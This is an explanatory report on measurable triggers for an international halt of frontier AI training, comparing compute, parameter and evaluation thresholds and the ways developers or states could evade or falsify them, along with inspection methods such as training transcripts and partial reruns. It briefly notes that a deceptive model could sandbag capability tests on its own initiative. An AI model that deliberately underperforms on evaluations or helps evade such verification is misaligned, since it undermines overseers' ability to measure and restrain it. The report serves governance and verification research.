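# How well indicators for halting AI training resist manipulation

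## What a training trigger is and what makes one hard to manipulate

Frontier AI training means building the most capable new AI models. In a halt agreement, states would agree to stop that work, for a time or until someone can show it is safe, because the next models might cause a catastrophe. Some of the agreements researchers have drafted would ban any training run above a fixed amount of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares drafts that set this limit anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* reports that the largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ in 2025, so the stricter drafts would ban runs smaller than some that developers have already done. Other plans tie the halt to what models can do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one from the AI Futures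 Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and let inspectors count chips and audit data centers until work restarts in 2040.

Each of these plans needs a trigger, meaning a measurable condition that obliges the parties to halt or restrict training once it is met.

No such agreement is in force or close to it. The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, have started a dialogue on AI that covers model testing and warnings about serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve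 humans, Bessent says* (2026). Verification is still mostly a subject for researchers. Later that month, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) asked how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into claims concrete enough to check. They concluded that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

### Why the trigger has to be a proxy

The parties want to limit danger, so the most direct trigger would be a limit on risk itself. Other industries set such limits. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent continued safe flight happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) considered this approach for AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and judged risk estimates too unreliable to settle a decision on their own. They also saw that a limit on estimated risk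 rewards whoever produces a low estimate. Waiting for actual harm is no better, because nobody can undo a catastrophe.

That leaves proxy indicators, which are easier to measure and tend to rise along with danger. The best known is the amount of computation used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that this is linked to risk only indirectly. More computation goes with fewer errors in the model's predictions, fewer errors go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities go with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and each one might give a developer a way to change the indicator without changing the danger.

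### The basic vocabulary

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training uses data to adjust the parameters so that the model's predictions improve. Language models process data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Adding parameters or tokens increases the arithmetic that training requires.

The unit for that arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. FLOP measures the total number of calculations, while FLOP/s measures the number per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate its speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in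 the European Union's AI Act, would occupy roughly a thousand of these chips for a year, and somewhat longer in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed. In a treaty, a limit on FLOP would apply to a training run, while a limit on FLOP/s would apply to equipment. A developer who respects the equipment limit can still complete a very large run by taking longer.

Developers have usually done most of a model's training computation in one long run, called pre-training. Post-training is any further training, such as fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that post-training improvements can yield gains equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. Developers have since relied more on post-training, and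 heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes capability improvements as increasingly coming from it.

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Each answer takes very little compute, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and the total can exceed the compute used to train it. Because the same chips can do both jobs, an inspector who finds a busy data center can't tell from that alone whether anyone is training a model there.

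Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) lists a hostile version, in which someone copies a model's abilities by querying it repeatedly. Either way, the new model benefits from computation counted in the older model's total but not in its own.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total computing speed. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

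### Evasion cost and verifiability

Two properties determine how well a trigger resists manipulation. Evasion cost is the money, time or model quality a party gives up to stay under the threshold while still building the model it was meant to catch. Verifiability is how well an outsider can establish the indicator's true value without trusting the party under inspection.

Heim and Koessler give two reasons for counting operations. With a given architecture and training method, a developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold gets a less capable model. And the companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data.

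An indicator can have one of these properties without the other. A model's parameter count is easy to verify for anyone with access to the model, but a developer can sometimes reduce it with little loss of quality. Conversely, a large computing cluster is hard to do without, but if its owner never declares it, an outsider has to find it before measuring anything.

The cost of verification can also decide whether an agreement survives. Gan models a pause between two rival countries, each of which would gain by advancing in secret. The pause can hold only if enough monitoring to discourage cheating costs no more than each country gains from cooperating. Because both sides keep adding chips during the pause, a cheater needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. That leaves the other country less time to respond, so deterrence takes more monitoring. In Gan's worked example, cooperation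 lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules cooperation out from the start. The inputs are illustrative, so the month counts should not be used for planning, but the example shows that an indicator that is expensive to check can prevent or end a pause that both sides would otherwise prefer.

### Five ways an indicator can fail

The following problems work differently and need different remedies, though people tend to call them all "gaming the threshold".

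Developers can relabel training compute so that less of it is counted, because there is no agreed standard for measuring it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run and omit earlier test runs and later fine-tuning, whereas the EU's law counts everything intended to raise a model's capabilities before release, including the generation of artificial training data. Under a narrow rule, a developer can record the same operations as research or data preparation. This changes neither the work the chips do nor the resulting model, so the developer gives up almost nothing by doing it. The remedy is tighter definitions, along with inspectors who can see the activity that falls outside them.

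Restructuring changes the work itself so that it stays below the threshold. If the threshold is a parameter count, for example, engineers can prune a trained model, removing parameters that contribute little, without necessarily making it less capable. A developer might also split one large project into several smaller ones or use distillation. Developers can do all of this openly and within the letter of the rule. Evasion cost is the most useful measure here, because some restructuring sacrifices almost nothing and some ruins the model.

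Concealment means hiding evidence of the training from inspectors without changing the training itself, for example by not declaring a data center or by falsifying the logs at a declared one. Better treaty wording does not help with this, because the problem is detection. Verifiability is the criterion that covers it.

Influencing the test is possible whenever the indicator is a result that someone has to elicit, such as a score on a capability evaluation. A company may choose favourable tests or prepare a model to do badly on them. Heim and Koessler add that a deceptive model could underperform on its own initiative. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and it is the only failure here in which the model itself can be the evader. The general problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people have something to gain by moving it.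 For example, a developer facing a limit on benchmark scores can build a model that scores poorly on the benchmark but still excels at the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

A fixed threshold drifts, or weakens as technology improves, even if no one tries to evade it. This happens mainly because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Heim and Koessler therefore treat efficiency gains as natural progress rather than circumvention.

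That distinction is fair for a reporting rule but looks less secure under a halt. If a treaty freezes the number of operations, efficiency becomes the main way left to improve a model, and developers will put their best people on it. Efficiency gains that would otherwise have been natural progress are then partly a response to the limit. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) concludes that a durable halt has to address computation, algorithms and data together, so that advances in one do not cancel the limits on another.

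### A company and a state are different evaders

An indicator's performance also depends on who is trying to evade it. The evader may be a company whose government has joined the agreement and intends to keep it, or a state hiding its own program. A government that signs and then secretly shields a favoured national company belongs in the second category, because inspectors are denied access in the same way.

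Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of ways to find undeclared computing capacity shows that the methods available depend on whether the evader is a company or a state. Satellites can be used without anyone's permission. Aircraft and drones see more detail but need access to the airspace, which a state can refuse. Electricity records can reveal the steady, heavy load of a data center if the utility hands them over. When the evader is a company and its government cooperates, all three methods are available, along with building permits, sales records and reports from legally protected whistleblowers. When the evader is a state, it may control the utility and the permit office.

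Satellites are therefore the main physical method that still works when the opponent changes. Koopmanschap and Barten find that facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If someone does, the researchers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but there is no public evidence of how much better.

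The same indicator can resist manipulation by one evader and fail against another. For example, if a company rents the chips for a training run, the provider's records offer a check on the number of operations used that the company does not control. No independent provider has such records when a state trains a model in an undeclared facility, and the official total may be accurate for every declared site yet omit that run. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden capacity decides whether verification succeeds. Unless inspectors can find it, they monitor only the computing power that the parties choose to show them.

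### The 2024 ranking

Heim and Koessler made an early attempt to score the candidates side by side. They called it a first pass, and it is still a reasonable place to start. Their metrics include loss, which is the amount of error in a model's predictions, and effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upwards for better algorithms.

| Metric | Difficulty of circumvention | External verifiability | Correlation with risk |
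|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High | High | Medium |
| Loss | High | Medium | Medium to high |
| Amount and quality of training data | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium |
| Number of parameters | Medium | High | Low to medium |
| Effective compute | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Capability evaluations | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high |

Training compute is the only one of the six metrics with the top rating for both resistance to circumvention and verifiability, but its correlation with risk is only medium. Capability evaluations track risk more closely but are the easiest to circumvent. Their medium rating for verifiability may be too high, since Heim and Koessler say in their text that evaluations are difficult to verify externally. The verifier needs more information about the model, may have to rerun the tests, and in 2024 often lacked the expertise.

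The ranking does not cover chips, electric power or spending as metrics in their own right. This is a serious omission for a halt agreement, because chips and power in particular are physical, and an outsider can look for them without a developer's help.

A larger difficulty is that Heim and Koessler were scoring metrics for a different purpose. They had in mind rules like the EU's AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order, under which crossing a threshold meant notifying the government, testing the model and securing it against theft. For this they wanted an easily applied initial filter to pick out models for closer study. They advise pairing crude proxies with less burdensome and less definitive requirements, and reserving more burdensome ones for better measures of risk. A halt triggered by training compute alone would attach about the most burdensome requirement possible to a proxy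 they call very crude.

Using an indicator to halt training rather than to require reporting also affects its circumvention score. A developer that crosses a reporting threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and most would rather do that than weaken a model to avoid it. A developer that crosses a halt threshold loses the model and whatever commercial or military lead it promised. To avoid that, a company might redesign a training run, and a state might build a second data center. An indicator that is hard enough to evade for a reporting requirement can therefore be far too easy to evade for a halt.

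## Training operations and model size

A limit on training operations works only if governments that distrust each other can calculate the same number of operations for the same run. They can do this from the model or from the machines. A treaty should require both calculations, because a false entry in one tends to produce an implausible result in the other.

### Two ways to count a run

The calculation from the model starts with a single token. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works back through the model to find how each parameter should change, and that takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

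training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The calculation from the hardware needs no knowledge of the model:

training FLOP ≈ chips × rated speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. In training it stays well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

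*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail about a small model to try both methods. Open-1B has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, so the model-side count is 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training took 27.8 days on 48 H100s at about 5% utilization. At a rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, the hardware-side count is 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, 50% more.

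An inspector could explain most of that gap. The developers measured 5.1% utilization in a speed test that left out the record-keeping used in the real run. The record-keeping cut the speed from about 217,000 tokens per second to 169,000, which implies a utilization of about 4% in the real run and a count of 4.6 × 10²¹. The remaining difference, roughly a fifth, probably comes from operations that the factor of six ignores, such as those that relate the tokens in a passage to one another.

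A larger case shows how the comparison can reveal a wrong input. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has a mixture-of-experts design, which means it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training took 2.664 million H800-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, that much chip time would yield 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would mean that the chips ran at six times their rated speed. Using only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or a plausible utilization of about 35%. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) does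 a similar calculation and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours from the design alone, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for the full training.

However, the check is only as reliable as the utilization figure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, and that no simple measurement reveals it. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilization and 14 million at 20%. A developer who achieves 40% but reports 20% can therefore attribute 14 million hours to a run that took 7 million, leaving enough hours for a second run of the same size.

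Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume efficient operation and accept only as many chip-hours as an efficient run would need. Developers could then no longer hide extra computation by claiming that a run was inefficient, but the rule would penalize honest developers with slow software. If inspectors had assumed 40% efficiency, Open-1B's developers could have accounted for at most an eighth of their chip time. Baker and colleagues would offer such developers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, and perhaps compensation.

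The total also depends on whether repeated calculations count. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP makes the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The repeats add nothing to the model, so a limit should probably exclude them. But a developer can then blame repeats for other chip activity, so the treaty also needs to cap how much repetition it accepts.

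The number format also affects how many operations a chip can do in a given time. Denain and Wu put an H800's speed at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in a 16-bit format and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ in an 8-bit one, about 50% more. Much of the arithmetic in Open-1B's training used 8-bit integers, which are not floating-point numbers. A treaty that limited only floating-point operations, read literally, would miss that work. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, avoided this by counting integer operations too. Switching formats did make Open-1B less accurate. By the end of training, its prediction error was about 0.2 nats (the usual unit) higher than that of a comparison model trained in a 16-bit floating-point format. That is a real drawback for an evader, but a drafter can close the loophole by adding two words to the definition.

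### Why a size limit does not limit operations

Model size is a flawed trigger because parameters are only one of the two factors in the model-side formula. A developer can increase training operations by raising the other factor, without making the model larger.

Under the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline for getting the most from a fixed amount of computation, developers use about 20 training tokens per parameter. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, that means training about 289 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. The same number of operations can also train 70 billion parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens. A ban on models above 100 billion parameters would stop the first run and allow the second, although both use the same chips for the same time.

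The smaller model may be somewhat worse for the same computation, since 340 tokens per parameter is far from the guideline. But developers already make this choice without a treaty, largely because small models cost less to run. Open-1B was trained on about 250 tokens per parameter, and OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, was trained on ten times as many tokens as Open-1B. Data is probably the tighter constraint. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a forecast that language models will have used all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. A developer who needs four times the tokens may therefore have to buy private data or generate artificial text, but neither is a serious obstacle for a company that can afford the run.

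Mixture-of-experts designs make the limit harder to define, because drafters would have to choose between counting total and active parameters, and engineers would then design around that choice. DeepSeek-V3 used about as many operations as an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters would have used on the same data, yet it stores 18 times as many parameters. If the treaty counts total parameters, a developer can switch to an ordinary design and reduce the count without reducing the number of training operations. If it counts active parameters, DeepSeek-V3 would rank below the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above, despite having nearly ten times as many parameters in total.

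A developer can train a large model, prune it, and present the smaller result for inspection. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the largest size the model reached during training. Inspectors could check that only by examining the training history, so a size limit would lose its main advantage, which was that they could read the number off the finished model. Weight sharing, which uses the same parameters at several places in the model, lowers the parameter count without an equal cut in operations. Even when developers report the count honestly, it depends on the counting convention. Open-1B has 1.61 billion parameters with its vocabulary tables included and 1.08 billion without them.

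Model size is a poor trigger for halting training because it is easy to manipulate and engineers already know all the techniques for doing so. Every declaration should still include it, because inspectors need it to calculate the number of training operations.

### What an operation count can leave out

Developers cannot lower a count of operations by substituting another factor, so those who want to lower it have to look for training that the rule does not cover. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can raise a model's capabilities without a matching increase in its official count: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding an existing model, and using more computation when the model answers. The last happens after training, so no definition of a training run will capture it. The other three depend on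 which operations are counted, and changing the counting rules can address most of them.

Fine-tuning is the simplest way around a limit on training operations. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and as a derivative below that. Under a halt, developers could get around a fixed allowance like this by fine-tuning repeatedly. Three rounds of 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations would add 8.7 × 10²⁵ to a model without exceeding the threshold, unless the rule added the rounds together. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a ratio instead. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider once the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. That works for assigning legal duties, but a halt would need to count the original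 training and the modification together, regardless of who did each.

A new model's count should likewise include the operations used to train the model it started from. Building on another company's model is no longer rare. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, built its Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and attributes 85% of Composer's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. If each company declared only its own share, neither declaration would show the total.

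Expansion means adding parameters to a trained model, for example by duplicating some of its layers, and then training it further. Suppose a developer trains a 35-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, doubles its size, and trains it on another 10 trillion. The two stages take 2.1 × 10²⁴ and 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer describes the second stage as a new run, it leaves out the first stage's compute, which is a third of the total.

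Inheritance rules need a way to detect an undeclared parent model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) considers a developer who reports one long run as many short ones, each beginning where the previous one ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that every run begin from random numbers that a known generator produces from a short seed. Inspectors can regenerate those numbers to check whether the model started from scratch. A halt could require each run to start either from verified random numbers or from a declared parent whose operation count it inherits.

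Distillation is much harder to fix, because the new model gains the older model's abilities by training on its text, without using any of its parameters. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models. The value of those answers came from the older model's own training. A rule could count the operations that generated them, but these are few. If each exchange ran to 10,000 tokens and the older model had 100 billion active parameters, generating them all would take about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 0.3% of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

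Counting all of that training toward the student model's total would be too strict, because the web now contains so much AI-written text that almost any new model learns from older ones to some degree. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, but they can't tell whether this comes from deliberate distillation or ordinary web data. A more workable rule would forbid deliberate training on the outputs of models above the threshold and require developers to show where their data came from. Baker and colleagues describe tracing the origins of random samples from a dataset, but warn that the stated origins may be difficult to confirm.

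Synthetic data that a developer generates for its own use is easier to count, and generating it can take a lot of compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the computing time and estimated carbon emissions for Olmo 3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Generating synthetic data took about 4.9 million hours on AMD processors, while the final training runs took 1.5 million hours on H100s. The chips differ too much to compare hours directly, but the estimated emissions were about equal, at 675 tonnes for the data and 647 for the final runs. A definition limited to the final run, unlike the EU's, would leave out roughly half of the combined energy use.

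The operations in a discarded run should count toward the final model if any parameters or generated data passed from that run to the next. They would count if the developer kept an intermediate version and restarted from it, but not if the run failed and the developer deleted the result. Failed runs also teach the developer what works. A count for a single model does not include that contribution, so capturing it requires an audit of all the developer's research compute.

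Wide definitions of training compute can discourage safety work. Casper and co-authors (2025) proposed seven principles for compute accounting, partly to avoid this. The concern is serious under a halt, because if safety testing and safety fine-tuning counted toward the limit, a developer close to it could save operations by doing less of both. But exempting safety training would create a new loophole, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. It would probably be better to exempt testing, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and to count everything that changes them, along with the compute used to generate data for that purpose.

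### How large post-training has become

In 2024, there was a reasonable case for leaving post-training out of compute totals. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so omitting it changed the total by less than the error in most estimates.

| Model | What the share covers | Share of the model's compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training | 0.2% of chip-hours |
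| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | Post-training specific to this version | 0.6% of chip-hours |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Post-training specific to this version | 8% of chip-hours |
| Composer 2.5 | All training added to Kimi K2.5 | 85%, in the company's own accounting |

Post-training took about 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%, which fits the old argument that post-training uses a small share of training compute. But part of that post-training distilled reasoning ability from DeepSeek-R1, a separate series of models, and the 0.2% excludes the compute used to build R1.

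The two Olmo models share a base model but differ in their final training. The Think version learned to reason at length before answering through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model generated attempts averaging more than 10,000 tokens, and Morrison and colleagues attribute 87% of this stage's energy use to generating them. The chips that updated the parameters sat idle about three quarters of the time because the attempts were not ready.

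The 1% rule holds for Olmo 3 Think when training is measured in operations, but not when it is measured in chip time. The chips updating the model processed 18.7 billion tokens, which comes to 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual formula. Pre-training took 1.05 million H100-hours, or between 6 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the utilization rates that Denain and Wu assume. The updates therefore took about half a percent as many operations as pre-training. Generating the attempts adds perhaps a third to that, or more if the developers discarded many of them.

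In frontier models, reinforcement learning can add well over 1% to the operations used in pre-training. xAI reports that it ran reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours in total. If each stage took half of that time, pre-training at 25% utilization would amount to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, and Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilization in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, it would add 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40% of the pre-training total, and even at 1% it would add about 4%. The assumption of an equal split would have to be badly wrong for reinforcement learning to add only 1%.

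There is also evidence that developers should keep shifting computation toward reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of a training budget to spend on it rose across the tested range, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Performance changed little near the optimum, and frontier models are more than a hundred times larger, so the exact figures may not carry over.

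A halt that exempted post-training would let a developer stop pre-training just below the threshold and continue with reinforcement learning indefinitely. The rule must also state that generating the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning counts as training. This is technically inference, so a developer could otherwise report most of the chip time as ordinary use of a finished model.

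### Checking a declared run

Even with a sound definition, inspectors need evidence that a developer's declaration is true. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit proposes repeating small parts of it, chosen at random, and tying the developer's records to physical chips.

The developer keeps what Shavit calls a training transcript: the data in the order it was used, the settings, and copies of the model's parameters saved at intervals (checkpoints). Built-in software on each chip pauses at random moments to record a hash of the parameters in memory. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, so it identifies the contents without revealing them. Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips, collect the hashes, and ask the developer for the transcript that produced each one.

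Inspectors then choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Starting from the earlier checkpoint, they run the recorded procedure on the recorded data and measure how far the result is from the later checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance is within a small tolerance. To protect trade secrets, they do this on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Once the transcript passes these checks, inspectors can calculate the number of operations directly from it.

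Inspections look feasible for large runs. Shavit estimated that, with 10 million advanced chips worldwide, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a 10²⁵ FLOP run within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that takes roughly 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The 90% figure applies to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run exceeds the limit can't show a violation. A treaty meant to catch every run above 10²⁵ FLOP would have to set its inspection target at half that.

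Partial reruns catch widespread falsification easily. If a developer invents 5% of the segments and a rerun always exposes an invented one, 60 random reruns have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, random reruns will probably miss a single false segment. Baker and colleagues describe a developer who joins the records of two different runs into one, so that only the join is false. To catch this, inspectors need tests that take little enough compute to apply to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters.

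Under a halt, a cheater may find it more natural to exaggerate harmless work. Inspectors who compare a data center's declared work with its total chip time will look for a shortfall, which the cheater has to fill. Baker and colleagues list ways to do this, including claiming to have repeated a job more times than it was actually run and padding code with calculations that the chips never performed. They consider the padding the hardest to detect.

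Even an honest computation may fail to match its rerun exactly, as *Hawkeye* (2026) points out. Computers round their results, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different answers, and these differences accumulate over a long run. Inspectors therefore have to allow a tolerance, and a cheater can try to stay within it.

Open-1B is the first large demonstration that developers can remove this tolerance. Its software fixes the order of every addition and the source of every random number, so anyone can replay a step on a single ordinary computer and get the same result down to the last bit. Many auditors can together check the whole run by each replaying a few steps. However, the software is much slower than standard software, which processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second on six servers and 6.8 times as many on one. Shavit argued that developers would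 accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%, and by that standard a fivefold slowdown is unacceptable for a commercial frontier run. It may be tolerable for the few runs that a halt agreement permits by exception, where speed matters less.

Donaghy and colleagues also had advantages that inspectors of a rival state would lack. They wanted their model to be auditable, published all the data, and covered only pre-training. Reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, is harder to verify. One of the best defences against forged transcripts is to make the developer commit to a random data order before training begins, but this is difficult in reinforcement learning because the model creates the data during training. Shavit notes this difficulty, as do Baker and colleagues, but neither paper offers a tested solution.

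### Why verified records cannot rule out an undeclared run

Even a flawless transcript proves only that one training run happened as described. As Shavit acknowledges, publishing transcripts of some large runs would not show that a company had done no others.

Inside known data centers, inspectors can narrow the gap by measuring total chip-hours, subtracting those that verified work explains, and investigating the rest. Small errors matter because the totals are so large. A cluster of 100,000 H100s provides 876 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 44 million are enough for about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilization, or five runs at the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues accept that measurement from outside the chips suits agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared fraction. A strict halt can't tolerate one, at least while single companies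 own clusters of this size, unless it also requires them to switch off or remove most of the chips.

Subtraction also requires a known total, which inspectors don't have for an undeclared site. They must first find the site through physical signs such as its power demand.

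## Audits of all research compute

Counting the operations used to train one model misses most of the computing behind it. Denain and Wu found that final training runs make up a minority of developers' spending on research compute, with the rest including experiments and abandoned runs. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose plan has a pause in 2035, proposed auditing all research compute. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each AI company publish the share of its compute that goes into making AI more capable, and that an independent auditor check the figure. Companies would then lower that share to slow development, which the group calls pacing.

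Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* why research compute should be measured as well as training compute. If a rule only delays training runs, researchers keep finding better algorithms. The unused improvements accumulate, and capabilities can jump with the next approved run. Rivals could also steal the improvements before then. A halt that limited only large training runs would have the same weakness.

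### From chip-hours to a published share

The company first logs every workload on its chips, and the chip-hours it used, in one database. Each entry belongs to one of four types: research and development, answering customers' requests, answering requests from inside the company, and monitoring. A research entry lists the person responsible, the code and the datasets. It also links to any jobs or AI agents the work started, so an auditor can follow a chain of automated experiments. Entries for customer requests record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training. They include a transcript unless the company has promised not to keep the customer's data. Without a transcript, an auditor can see how long a model ran but not what it did.

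Companies use several kinds of chip, so the second step converts all compute into a common unit such as H100-equivalent hours. The conversion ratios affect the result. Suppose a company serves customers on 50,000 H100s and does research on 50,000 newer chips. If each new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes 71% of the total. If it counts as 2, research takes 67%. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, which would let outsiders redo the calculation.

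Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers identify which workloads improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen include work that also improves safety. The category covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training itself, and the company's own use of AI models for any of these. The company then estimates its idle compute, such as spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. An idle chip has no workload to inspect, so an auditor needs other evidence that it was idle, such as its electricity use.

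Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a hypothetical company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
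| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%.

Companies might publish figures like these every two weeks, along with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. They would also describe about 30 projects they had labelled as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the compute each used. If a tenth of the compute under that label went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include some of it 96% of the time. Whether anyone noticed would depend on how truthfully the company described the project.

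Dean and Larsen therefore want misreporting to carry a penalty. They would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They expect this to make companies do a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not lying.

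Lifland divides the last step, the outside audit, into two jobs. Auditors have to establish that the company used the compute they can see the way it claims, and that it has no other compute.

### What counts as capabilities work

Classifying research as safety or capabilities is the hardest step to define, because much research, probably most, improves both. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from 2026, describes the distinction as very difficult for a regulator to draw. Companies know far more about their research than a regulator does.

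That proposal avoids the problem by requiring publication. A company would have to spend a minimum share of its compute, for example 25%, on safety research and publish the code and results. If it used this compute for capabilities research, it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. However, researchers may avoid testing safety methods on the company's best production code, since publication would leak it. Under a halt, publication would also give any capabilities advances to countries outside the agreement.

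Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that still slows progress when companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape it, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be a very simple definition that works. They exclude some activities anyway, partly so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety, and partly because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do.

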